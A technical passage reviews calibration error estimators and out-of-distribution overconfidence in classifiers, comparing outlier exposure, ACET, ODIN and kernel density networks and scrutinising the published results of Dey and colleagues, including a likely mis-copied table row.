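Wide bins have the opposite fault, since they let errors cancel. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022) report in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* that most researchers use 10, 15 or 20 bins, with no consensus on the number. Dey and colleagues use 20 for their tabular data. Kängsepp and colleagues prove that computing a binned ECE amounts to fitting a correction function, with one sloping piece per bin, to the test labels and measuring how much it changes the confidences. They therefore choose the number of bins by cross-validation, as they would any other setting in model fitting.

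No method can estimate calibration error reliably for every classifier and every dataset. Two inputs rarely receive exactly the same confidence, so the data usually contain only one label at each confidence level, and accuracy could in principle change sharply between neighbouring levels. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) quantifies this limit for the squared calibration error. If a classifier's outputs cover an interval around 0.5, any estimator's average is off by about 0.125 or more on some data distributions, however many inputs the analyst collects. Estimators therefore have to assume that accuracy changes fairly smoothly with confidence.

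#### Estimators without bins

Chatterjee and Barber's own estimator, rankECE, sorts the inputs by predicted probability and compares neighbours. Writing rᵢ for the outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability of the i-th input in this order, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} r_i\,r_{i+1}$$

If two neighbours both have a predicted probability of 0.8 but the true rate is 0.6, each r averages −0.2 and their product averages 0.04, the square of the error. If the classifier is calibrated, the chance deviations of the two labels are independent and the product averages 0. This method doesn't require choosing a number of bins, and its estimate never exceeds the true squared error on average. It can be applied to confidence by using whether the prediction is correct as the outcome. Because the method estimates a squared gap, its counterpart on OOD inputs is the average of (cᵢ − π)² rather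 than the OCE.

Kernel methods estimate accuracy at a given output as a weighted average of the labels of all other inputs, with more weight on inputs whose outputs are similar. The *bandwidth* determines how quickly the weight falls off. *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration* (Zhou, Popordanoska and Blaschko, 2026) shows that maximum likelihood, the usual way of choosing the bandwidth, tends to make it far too small. In the extreme case, the estimated accuracy at each point is just the label of the nearest neighbour. A perfectly calibrated output of 0.8 would then have an average estimated squared error of 0.16, entirely because of noise in the labels.

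Zhou and colleagues' remedy splits the Brier score into calibration error and refinement. Noise in the estimated accuracy raises the calibration error and lowers the refinement term by the same amount, so it cancels in their sum. They can check this sum against the Brier score computed directly from the labels, and they choose the bandwidth at which the reconstructed scores come closest to the observed ones.

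On simulated data, where the true calibration error is known, Zhou and colleagues' new method was the most accurate of those they tried for errors measured one class at a time. The results on real data are harder to judge because nobody knows the networks' true calibration error. Zhou and colleagues computed a reference value with their own method on a larger pool of data, which may favour that method. For one CIFAR-10 network and 20,000 inputs, the new method missed the reference value by 0.0007 on average, compared with 0.0115 for maximum likelihood and 0.0019 for 15 equal bins. For one CIFAR-100 network, the equal bins did better, at 0.0036 against 0.0082 for the new method.

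Of these recent estimators, the one in *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most suitable for direct comparison with the OCE, because it targets the average absolute gap. It measures how much correcting the classifier's outputs would improve a specially built score. It can also split the error into overconfidence and underconfidence, which correspond to the excess E and the shortfall S that make up the OCE. An analyst can therefore report overconfidence on ordinary and OOD inputs in the same form.

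#### More than the top class

Both ECE and OCE use only the largest probability. The total variation error on OOD inputs uses every class, so the in-distribution calibration error reported with it should too. Berta and colleagues define a multiclass calibration error that sums the absolute gaps over all classes, and half of that error has the same form as the total variation error.

Calibration error over the whole list of class probabilities is hard to estimate when there are many classes. Popordanoska, Sayer and Blaschko, in *A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator*, found that binned estimates were poor even with 20,000 inputs and only four or eight classes, because the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of classes. Their kernel estimator did much better in that test. Zhou and colleagues still leave ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, out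 of their whole-list comparison because the data are too sparse.

#### Labels on which people disagree

An ECE can also be high because the labels omit disagreement between people. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) studied pairs of sentences that 100 people had each labelled with one of three relations. They imagined an oracle that outputs the exact share of votes for each relation. Its top choice always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 1, but its average confidence is 0.75 because people disagree. Its ECE is therefore 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model trained for the task, had a better ECE of 0.14, although its probabilities were much further from the votes.

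Adjusting RoBERTa's confidence lowered its ECE from 0.14 to 0.03. But the average total variation distance between its output and the votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer sentence pairs than before had almost no error. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) likewise argues that fitting a correction to majority labels can optimize the wrong quantity.

On data like these, a high ECE alongside a low OCE may reflect the majority labels more than the classifier. If there are enough votes per input, Baan and colleagues' distance is a better measure to report alongside the OOD results. It compares the whole output with the votes for each input, then averages over inputs. The total variation error does the same on OOD inputs, using the class prior instead of the votes.

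## Making a classifier return to the class prior

Ordinary classifiers tend to have a high OCE because nothing in their design lowers confidence on inputs far from the training data. Adjusting the output afterward does not solve this, because two inputs with the same output get the same correction, even if only one is out of distribution. A fix has to use other information about the input or change how the classifier is trained.

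### Why confidence stays high far from the data

A neural network computes a score for each class. The *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In a ReLU network, every unit either passes its value on or outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, each score is an *affine* function of the input, meaning a weighted sum of the input's values plus a constant. The switching points divide the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, or *polytopes*, each with its own affine function for each score. Because finitely many regions cover an unbounded space, some must be unbounded.

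Hein and colleagues write the scores in one region as f(x) = Vx + a, where V has one row of weights for each class. Their theorem assumes that V never has two identical rows in any region. For almost every input x, there is then a class k whose probability tends to 1 as we multiply x by an ever larger number α:

$$\hat P(k\mid\alpha x)\;\to\;1\quad\text{as }\alpha\to\infty$$

The proof follows the straight line from the origin through x. Because the regions are convex, the line cannot re-enter one it has left, so after finitely many crossings it stays in one region. From there, every score changes at a constant rate. The gap between the score with the highest rate and the others keeps growing, so the softmax probability of that class approaches 1. The theorem includes the words "almost every" because two classes could tie for the highest rate, though only in a negligible set of directions.

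If one class's score lead over another grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, confidence is 0.73 at distance 2, 0.993 at distance 10 and 0.99995 at distance 20. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all scores by the same number, only delays this rise. If the scores are divided by 10, confidence reaches 0.993 at distance 100 instead of distance 10.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues multiplied noise images by increasing factors until their ordinary CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor needed was 8.1, at which most of the results were no longer valid images. Within the valid range, a network can be overconfident because ordinary training does not constrain its output where there are no data.

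Decision trees have a milder form of the problem. A tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the animal weighs more than 30 kg, until the input reaches a leaf. It then outputs the class frequencies of the training examples that reached the same leaf. If all the clinic's animals above 30 kg were dogs, the tree gives "dog" a probability of 1 at both 80 kg and 8,000 kg. A random forest averages many trees. Its output stops changing beyond the outermost threshold of every tree, so its confidence stays at the level it reached at the edge of the data.

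Other designs behave differently. Hein and colleagues also study radial basis function networks, whose scores are sums of bumps centred on the training points x_l:

$$f_k(x)=\sum_{l}\alpha_{kl}\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_l\rVert^2}$$

Far from all the training points, every score is close to zero, and equal scores give a uniform output. Let A be the largest value, over all pairs of classes, of the summed absolute differences between their weights α. Every probability is then within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

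$$r^2\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{A}{\log(1+K\varepsilon)}$$

With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, a distance of 2.64 is enough. Adding log P(k) to the score of each class k would make the output tend to the class prior instead of the uniform distribution.

### Switching to the prior with a detector

The simplest remedy is to put an OOD detector in front of the unmodified classifier. If the detector flags an input, the system outputs the class prior. Otherwise it outputs the classifier's probabilities.

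Suppose there are ten equally common classes, the detector flags 90% of OOD inputs, and the classifier's mean confidence on the other 10% is 0.8. The flagged inputs have a gap of 0 and the others an average gap of 0.7, so

$$\mathrm{OCE}=0.9\times 0+0.1\times(0.8-0.1)=0.07$$

The detector will also flag some ordinary inputs. Suppose it flags 5% of them, and the system keeps the classifier's predicted label, which is right for 90% of the flagged inputs. Their confidence is now 0.1, which is 0.8 too low, so they add at most 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 to the ECE. The system could instead draw a label at random from the prior. The flagged inputs would then be calibrated, but only about 10% of their labels would be right, and overall accuracy would fall by 0.04.

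As Dey and colleagues point out, a detector does not improve calibration on the inputs it lets through, but a designer can calibrate the classifier on ordinary inputs before adding the detector. The sudden switch to the class prior is a more serious weakness, since two nearly identical photographs can get confidences of 0.95 and 0.10 if they fall on opposite sides of the detector's threshold.

Mixing the two outputs avoids the switch. If s(x) is the estimated probability that the input is in-distribution and p(y|x) is the classifier's output, the system can return

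$$s(x)\,p(y\mid x)+\bigl(1-s(x)\bigr)\,P(y)$$

For a photograph of a cactus, the clinic's classifier might output 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.02 for toad. If s is 0.2, mixing these outputs with the priors of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gives 0.74, 0.18 and 0.08.

Meinke and colleagues use this formula with 1/K in place of P(y), and design the detector so that s tends to 0 far from the data. Their detector is a ReLU network whose last layer has only negative weights. The units feeding that layer never output negative values, so if any unit's output keeps growing as the input moves away from the data, the detector's score falls without limit. The proof requires at least one such output to keep growing, and one did in every case the researchers checked. The classifier can have any architecture, and adding the detector barely changed its accuracy.

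The detector also depends on how common OOD inputs are. Meinke and colleagues train theirs as though half of all inputs were OOD, which makes s too low for most uses. Adding a constant to the detector's score corrects this. For CIFAR-10 they chose a constant of 3, which multiplies the odds that an input is ordinary by about 20 and corresponds to 5% of inputs being OOD.

A detector of this kind must be trained on examples of OOD inputs, and random noise is a poor choice. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that an ideal detector trained to separate ordinary images from uniform noise ranks inputs exactly by their density under the distribution of ordinary images. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, who wrote the paper, see little reason to expect such a detector to recognise photographs of unfamiliar objects as OOD.

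One can also calculate s from explicit densities. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) adds two Gaussian mixtures (weighted sums of bell-shaped densities) to a ReLU classifier, one for ordinary inputs and one for outliers. The paper derives an explicit distance from the training data beyond which the classifier's output is nearly uniform.

### Training on outliers

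Instead of adding a detector, a designer can train the classifier itself to give low confidence on outside examples. Hendrycks and colleagues call this *outlier exposure*. With the class prior as its target, the training loss would be

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\bigl[-\log q(y\mid x)\bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Bigl[-\sum_{k}P(k)\log q(k\mid x)\Bigr]$$

where q is the classifier's output. The first part is the usual loss on labelled examples. The second is smallest when the output on an outlier equals the prior, and λ sets its weight. Hendrycks and colleagues use 1/K instead of P(k), and a λ of 0.5 for images.

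Outlier exposure is more closely related to the detector than it seems. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that, with the uniform target, the ideal classifier for this loss returns the same mixture as before:

$$q(y\mid x)=s(x)\,p(y\mid x)+\frac{1-s(x)}{K}$$

The classifier therefore has to learn a detector implicitly. s(x) is the probability that x is ordinary in an imagined population with λ outliers for every ordinary input. When λ is 0.5, a third of the inputs in this population are outliers.

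This can also lower confidence on ordinary inputs. Suppose an image is equally likely to appear among the ordinary images and among the outliers, so s is 2/3, and its true posterior is 0.9 for one of ten classes. The ideal output for that class is then 0.63. If outliers are rare in actual use, the classifier is underconfident on such images. The effect is small when the two collections hardly overlap.

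The main requirement is a suitable collection of outliers. For their CIFAR classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web, with the CIFAR images removed. They found that 50,000 of these images worked almost as well as the whole collection, so variety mattered more than size. Adding noise to the training images did not produce useful outliers, because the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at recognising other outliers. Meinke and colleagues later switched to OpenImages because of concerns about offensive labels in 80 Million Tiny Images.

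If the outliers are too easy to recognise, the classifier can also learn to separate them from ordinary inputs by superficial cues that have little to do with their content. In the experiments with text, preprocessing the outliers to resemble the ordinary texts helped considerably.

Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, try to control calibration on ordinary inputs at the same time. They add a penalty on the squared difference between the network's average confidence on the training data and its training accuracy. This makes the two averages agree, but overconfidence on some inputs can still cancel underconfidence on others. Training accuracy may also be higher than accuracy on new inputs. If a network is right on 99% of its training images and 80% of new ones, the penalty pulls its confidence towards 0.99.

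The OCE uses only the largest probability, but Papadopoulos and colleagues explain why training on that alone is awkward. Lowering the largest probability raises the others, so a different class may have the largest probability in the next round of training, and the process may never settle. They therefore push all the probabilities towards 1/K at once.

Outlier exposure does not change the network's architecture, so a ReLU network trained with it is still affine on each outer region and the theorem still applies. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) reports that outlier exposure and classifiers with an extra "none of these" class both fail on inputs far from the data.

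### Training on noise chosen by a search

Hein and colleagues' method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), needs no outside photographs. It trains on noise images. For each noise image Z, a shorter version of the search described earlier looks nearby for the image u with the highest confidence. Training then lowers the confidence on u:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log q(y_i\mid x_i)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{Z}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert u-Z\rVert_\infty\le 0.3}\;\max_{k}\,\log q(k\mid u)\Bigr]$$

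ACET is slow to train because half of the images in each batch are noise, and the search takes 40 steps for each of them. In Dey and colleagues' experiments it took about two days on graphics processors, compared with about an hour for outlier exposure. Meinke and colleagues found it infeasible for images at ImageNet's resolution. Even on smaller images their results were inconsistent, and some training runs produced classifiers with almost no resistance to the search.

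ACET requires noise that almost never produces a realistic input, which is easy to find for photographs but harder for a table with a few columns. It also trains the classifier towards the lowest possible confidence, so when some classes are more common than others, the designer would have to replace the second term of the loss with one that moves predictions towards the class prior.

ACET moves overconfidence farther from the data but does not remove it. Hein and colleagues measured how much they had to scale up a noise image before the classifier reached 99.9% confidence. With ACET, the median factor rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

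### Kernel density networks and forests

Dey and colleagues keep the trained classifier's regions but replace the function inside them. They call the result a *kernel density network* (KDN) if the original classifier is a neural network and a *kernel density forest* (KDF) if it is a random forest. The method works on a classifier that has already been trained and needs no outliers.

#### Finding the regions and comparing them

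Two points belong to the same region of a network if they switch on exactly the same units, and to the same region of a forest if they reach the same leaf in every tree. A network can have an enormous number of regions, but the method keeps only those that contain training points, so it keeps at most one region per training point.

The method then measures how similar these regions are. For a forest, the similarity of two regions is the share of trees in which their points reach the same leaf. For a network, it is the product across layers of the share of units in the same state. If two regions agree on nine units out of ten in one layer and eight out of ten in the next, their similarity is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The *geodesic distance* between them is one minus the similarity, or 0.28. Because this distance depends on how the classifier processes the inputs, it can be large even for two points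 that are close together in the input space.

#### Estimating the densities

Many regions hold only a few training points, so the method borrows from similar regions. When it counts the points of class y in region r, a point in region s counts with weight

$$w_{rs}=(\text{similarity of } r \text{ and } s)^{\gamma\log n}$$

where n is the number of training points and γ is a setting chosen on held-out data. Points in region r itself have weight 1. With 10,000 training points and γ = 1, a similarity of 0.9 gives a weight of 0.38 and a similarity of 0.5 gives 0.002. With more data, the exponent grows and the method borrows less.

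Each region also gets one Gaussian density G_r, with a centre and spread estimated from the training points. For a new input x, the method finds the region r with the smallest geodesic distance and estimates the density of each class as

$$\hat f_y(x)=\frac{\tilde n_{ry}}{\tilde n_y}\,G_r(x)+\frac{b}{\log n}$$

Here ñ_ry is the weighted count of class y in region r, ñ_y is the sum of these counts over all regions, and b is a positive constant. Bayes' rule then turns the densities and the estimated priors into class probabilities.

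#### What the constant does

The classifier returns to the prior only because of the constant b/log n. All classes share the Gaussian of the nearest region, so without the constant, the Gaussian would cancel in Bayes' rule. The output would be the same throughout the region, however far the region extends, as in a leaf of a decision tree.

The table shows two equally common classes whose densities keep the ratio 8 to 1 as both decrease, with a constant of 0.1.

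| Density of class 1 | Density of class 2 | Confidence without the constant | Confidence with the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| 0.004 | 0.0005 | 0.89 | 0.51 |

The entry of 0.87 is (4 + 0.1)/(4 + 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.1). The constant 0.1 hardly matters near the data. When both densities are much smaller than 0.1, the constant makes the two classes look equally likely to produce the input, so Bayes' rule returns the priors. Adding the constant therefore builds the premise of equal densities into the classifier.

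Dey and colleagues set b to almost exactly 1, so the constant is about 0.11 with 10,000 training points. Halving it would take 100 million training points.

Densities also depend on the units of measurement, which the published formula does not take into account. If the clinic classifies animals by weight, densities of 4 and 0.5 per kilogram become 0.004 and 0.0005 per gram. With the constant b still at 0.1, the confidence for the same animal would fall from 0.87 to 0.51. A user therefore has to put the inputs on a sensible scale and check that b suits it.

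### How far the guarantee reaches

Dey and colleagues' Proposition 2 describes what happens far from the data. Let d_x be the ordinary distance from x to the nearest training point, and suppose the spreads of the Gaussians are neither zero nor unlimited. Then the output ĝ_y(x) satisfies

$$\lim_{d_x\to\infty}\hat g_y(x)=\hat P(y)$$

for every class y. The proof repeats the reasoning behind the table. As the distance grows, every Gaussian density tends to zero, which leaves only the constant times each prior, and the constant cancels. The limit is the *estimated* prior, which may differ from the true one.

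The proposition does not specify how far is far enough, and Dey and colleagues argue that no guarantee at a finite distance could hold for every training distribution. The required distance depends heavily on the number of dimensions. A one-dimensional Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a density of about 4 at its peak and 0.004 at 3.7 standard deviations from the centre. In 100 dimensions, a Gaussian with the same standard deviation in every direction has a peak density of about 10⁶⁰. Its density falls to 0.004 only at about 17 standard deviations, whereas points drawn from it typically lie about 10 standard deviations from the centre. If the standard deviation were 1 instead, the peak density would be about 10⁻⁴⁰, and the constant would far exceed the density even at the centre.

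For photographs, Dey and colleagues first pass each image through an encoder, a large network that turns it into a shorter list of numbers called *features*. They then fit the KDN to these features using only the network's last two layers, so the distance in the proposition is between features rather than images. The encoder may discard the details that distinguish a cactus from a cat, in which case the cactus would be close to the cats in feature space and receive a high confidence without contradicting the proposition.

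Images can't reach the limit either, because pixel values are bounded and so are the features that any fixed, continuous encoder computes from them. A KDN's OCE on photographs therefore depends on whether unfamiliar images land several standard deviations from the nearest Gaussian, which can only be determined by experiment.

### A method and a measure with the same target

Dey and colleagues designed their method to return to the class prior, and they also proposed OCE, which is lower when a method does this. A low OCE therefore shows that the method works as intended, but it is not independent evidence that the prior is the right output. In the Trunk simulation, the prior is far from the true posterior.

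The shared target need not make the comparison with outlier exposure and ACET unfair. Both methods aim for a uniform output, which equals the class prior in the experiments with photographs because all classes are equally common. If some classes were more common than others, a method trained towards the uniform distribution would be penalised for producing the output it was trained to produce.

A fairer test would use inputs whose labels someone can recover, such as the clinic's black images. The clinic could then compare the methods' log-loss without first agreeing on a target.

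## Published results and how the measure differs from detection scores

In almost all of Dey and colleagues' published tests, their kernel density networks (KDNs) and forests (KDFs) have a much lower OCE than the classifiers they are built from. Some of these results are more convincing than others, and the most striking, for images of house numbers, probably come from a different network.

### Simulated points

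The simulations are the only experiments in which the true posterior is known. Dey and colleagues use six, each with two equally common classes and 10,000 training points. In one of them, Gaussian XOR, the points form four round clouds at the corners of a square, and diagonally opposite clouds belong to the same class. (The printed description gives both classes the same centres. This must be a misprint, because nothing could then tell the classes apart.)

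Each simulation is repeated ten times, and the classifiers are compared on classification error, the Hellinger distance between estimated and true posteriors, and mean maximum confidence (MMC). For MMC, 1,000 points are drawn from each of several circles of increasing radius. The kernel methods are about as accurate as the original classifiers, and their posterior estimates are closer to the true posterior near the data. Far from the data, their MMC approaches 0.5, the largest class prior.

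The result near the data is stronger because it doesn't depend on accepting the prior as a target. The result far from the data mainly confirms that the method works as designed, even where the prior differs greatly from the true posterior, as in the Trunk simulation.

Dey and colleagues also compare two ways of finding the region nearest to a new point. Geodesic distance, which depends on how the original classifier processes the two points, works better than straight-line distance, and its advantage remains as the number of dimensions grows. They therefore use only geodesic distance in the remaining experiments.

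### Tables of data

For tabular data, Dey and colleagues used 45 datasets from OpenML-CC18, a public collection of classification tasks. They left out datasets with categorical features or missing values, and one other dataset on which neither a forest nor a network did better than chance. The original classifiers are forests of 500 fully grown trees and networks with four hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The OOD inputs are the points described earlier, on spheres with radii from 1 to 5 around the scaled training data.

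The results for classification error, ECE and OCE are all given as the reduction in error divided by the original classifier's error. This ratio can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit, so a method that raises OCE from 0.02 to 0.08 scores −3. Dey and colleagues sensibly report the median and interquartile range over the datasets instead of the mean. The median still gives little information about the datasets on which a method does worst.

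The kernel methods match or slightly beat the original classifiers on accuracy. They improve ECE about as much as isotonic and sigmoid regression do, the two standard corrections, which usually reduce accuracy somewhat in these experiments. On the spheres, the kernel methods greatly reduce the OCE, while the standard corrections do not help.

But those corrections are weak baselines for this test because they are fitted only to ordinary inputs. Dey and colleagues did not run any OOD methods on the tabular data because the available code only handles images.

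A useful comparison would have been a much simpler rule that returns the class prior for any input longer than 1 and the original classifier's prediction otherwise. All the training vectors have a length of at most 1, so this rule would hardly change ordinary predictions. Its OCE would be zero at every radius above 1 if its estimate of the prior were exact. The spheres therefore test whether a method can detect distance from the origin, which is easy. Points in the gaps between groups of training data would be harder to detect, because their length would not distinguish them from the training data.

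### Photographs

The experiments with photographs include stronger competing methods. Dey and colleagues start from a vision transformer, a type of large image network, pretrained on ImageNet. They fine-tune it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN, then test it on the other two datasets and on images of random pixels. Every method uses the same transformer, with 70% of the training data for fitting and 30% for calibration, and each experiment runs with five random seeds.

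The methods compared include the two standard corrections, outlier exposure and ACET, which trains on noise images chosen by a search. They also include ODIN, a detection method that rescales the network's scores and slightly alters each image before computing confidence. The table gives the published OCE values for most of the methods.

| Training images | OOD test images | Uncorrected | KDN | Isotonic | ACET | ODIN | Outlier exposure |
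|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (doubtful) | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | Noise | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
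| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| SVHN | Noise | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.15 |

Among all the methods in the paper, the KDN has the lowest OCE in five of the nine tests and ties for the lowest in two. ACET has a lower OCE in the other two, both on noise, which is unsurprising because ACET trains on noise. ACET's OCE of 0.90 on SVHN is the worst possible score for ten equally common classes.

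The KDN's average confidence does not always get close to the prior. Trained on CIFAR-100, it has an OCE of 0.12 on CIFAR-10 photographs, so its average confidence is 0.13, which is low but still thirteen times the prior of 0.01.

#### The cost on ordinary images

| Training images | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, KDN | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, KDN | ECE, ACET | ECE, ODIN | ECE, outlier exposure |
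|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.06% | 97.45% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.72% | 85.46% | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| SVHN | 93.52% | 92.84% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

On CIFAR-10, Dey and colleagues' method lowers accuracy by 0.61 percentage points, which raises the number of errors per 10,000 photographs from 194 to 255, an increase of nearly a third. They describe the method as "mostly preserving the classification accuracy", which is fair for many uses. Whether the lower OCE is worth the extra errors depends on how often OOD inputs occur.

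The ECE values support only part of what Dey and colleagues conclude from them. ACET and ODIN sometimes worsen calibration on ordinary images, but outlier exposure never raises the ECE in these results, at least to two decimals, and lowers it from 0.10 to 0.03 on CIFAR-100. Dey and colleagues write that all three methods worsen calibration on these images. They also describe the uncorrected transformers as already well calibrated, which seems inconsistent with an ECE of 0.10.

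Outlier exposure therefore comes closest to the KDN in overall performance. Its ECE is almost as good, and its accuracy is higher on all three training sets. Its main weakness is on unfamiliar photographs, where its OCE is 0.29 with CIFAR-10 training and 0.28 with CIFAR-100 training, compared with 0.12 for the KDN in both cases.

Dey and colleagues also report average confidence on the ordinary photographs that each classifier gets wrong. For CIFAR-10, this falls from 0.76 to 0.65 with the KDN. A lower value helps if people act on confident answers, but a method can also lower it by being less confident about everything. Focal loss, which gives less weight in training to examples the network already classifies confidently and correctly, has an even lower value, 0.56, and an ECE of 0.07.

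#### A row that probably belongs to another network

The results for CIFAR-10 training and SVHN testing need more caution than the others. An earlier version of the paper reported experiments with both the vision transformer and ResNet-50, an older kind of image network whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 78%. The final version reports only the transformer experiments, but for the seven methods that appear in both versions, its SVHN values exactly match the earlier ResNet-50 values, including the error bars. The neighbouring rows, for CIFAR-100 and noise, match the earlier transformer results.

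| Method | OCE on SVHN, final version | OCE on SVHN, transformer in the earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| KDN | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| Sigmoid regression | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| ACET | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| ODIN | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.04 | 0.11 |

A copying error seems the most likely explanation, and the paper's detection results support it. For the KDN on SVHN, the *false positive rate* at 95% is 0.08, meaning that 8% of OOD inputs pass a threshold set low enough to accept 95% of ordinary inputs.

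Suppose that the threshold applies to confidence, and call it t. Then 8% of the house numbers have a confidence of at least t, and since no confidence can be below 0.1,

$$\mathrm{OCE}\;\ge\;0.08\times(t-0.1)$$

An OCE of 0.01 therefore requires t to be at most about 0.23. But 5% of the ordinary photographs fall below t, so average confidence on ordinary photographs could be no higher than

$$0.95\times 1+0.05\times 0.23\approx 0.96$$

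The KDN's accuracy on those photographs is 0.9745 and its ECE rounds to zero, so its average confidence must be about 0.97. Rounding can explain only part of the conflict. With the earlier OCE of 0.08, there is no conflict. The other results for CIFAR-10 training all pass the same check.

With the earlier numbers, the KDN's advantage is smaller but still large. Isotonic regression still has an OCE of 0.34 despite an ECE of about zero, which supports the conclusion above that good calibration on ordinary inputs does not guarantee a low OCE. But the transformer would be about as confident on the "far" house numbers (0.44) as on the "near" CIFAR-100 photographs (0.47). The claim that a far test set can reveal much worse overconfidence than a near one would then rest on ResNet-50, which scored 0.87 on the far set and 0.30 on the near one.

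### Why detection scores measure something else

Most research on OOD inputs concerns detection, and its usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random ordinary input above a random OOD input. With confidence as the score and ties counting half,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(c_{\mathrm{ID}}>c_{\mathrm{OOD}})+\tfrac12\,P(c_{\mathrm{ID}}=c_{\mathrm{OOD}})$$

A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The formula contains only comparisons, so the AUROC depends on the order of the confidences and not on their size. If we replace every confidence c with h(c), where h is any strictly increasing function, the AUROC stays the same, but the OCE can change greatly.

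Three imaginary classifiers with ten equally common classes show how far apart the measures can be.

| Confidence on ordinary inputs | Confidence on OOD inputs | AUROC | OCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first classifier separates the two kinds of input perfectly, but a hospital that accepts every diagnosis with a confidence above 0.9 would accept all of the classifier's answers on foreign images. A threshold of 0.995 would prevent this, but the hospital would have to know to choose it. The AUROC measures what a well-chosen threshold could achieve, while the OCE measures how much the probabilities would mislead someone who trusts them as stated.

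Dey and colleagues' results contain real examples. The table shows OCE and AUROC side by side for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | CIFAR-100: OCE | CIFAR-100: AUROC | Noise: OCE | Noise: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| KDN | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| ACET | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| ODIN | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.99 |

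On CIFAR-100, isotonic regression and the KDN are almost equally good at detection, but isotonic regression's OCE is about four times the KDN's. ODIN detects noise much better than the uncorrected classifier, but its confidence on noise is further from the prior, so the two measures rank them in opposite orders. ACET's result on SVHN is the most extreme, with an AUROC of 0.98 and an OCE of 0.90, although that OCE comes from the doubtful row. The earlier value of 0.47 would still be poor, despite the good detection.

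The false positive rate at 95% is also a detection measure, but it describes only one threshold, the one that keeps 95% of the ordinary photographs. On noise, the uncorrected classifier has an AUROC of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.17. A classifier trained with dual focal loss, a variant of focal loss, has nearly the same AUROC, 0.86, but a false positive rate of 0.99. Its lowest-scoring 5% of photographs score below almost all the noise images, so the threshold lets in nearly all of the noise. The false positive rate is more useful than the AUROC to a designer who intends to use such a threshold.

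#### Which score produced each AUROC

Dey and colleagues do not specify in their appendix of detection results which score they used for each method. This matters because a method may use one number to detect OOD inputs and report another as its confidence.

The clearest case is ODIN, whose AUROC of 0.99 and OCE of 0.53 on noise may come from different outputs of the same system. In its usual form, ODIN divides the network's scores by a large number, often 1,000, which brings every confidence in a ten-class problem close to 0.1. But its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 97.97% and its ECE is 0.02, so its average confidence on those images must be at least about 0.95. The ECE and OCE therefore can't have been computed with such a large divisor, though the AUROC may have been.

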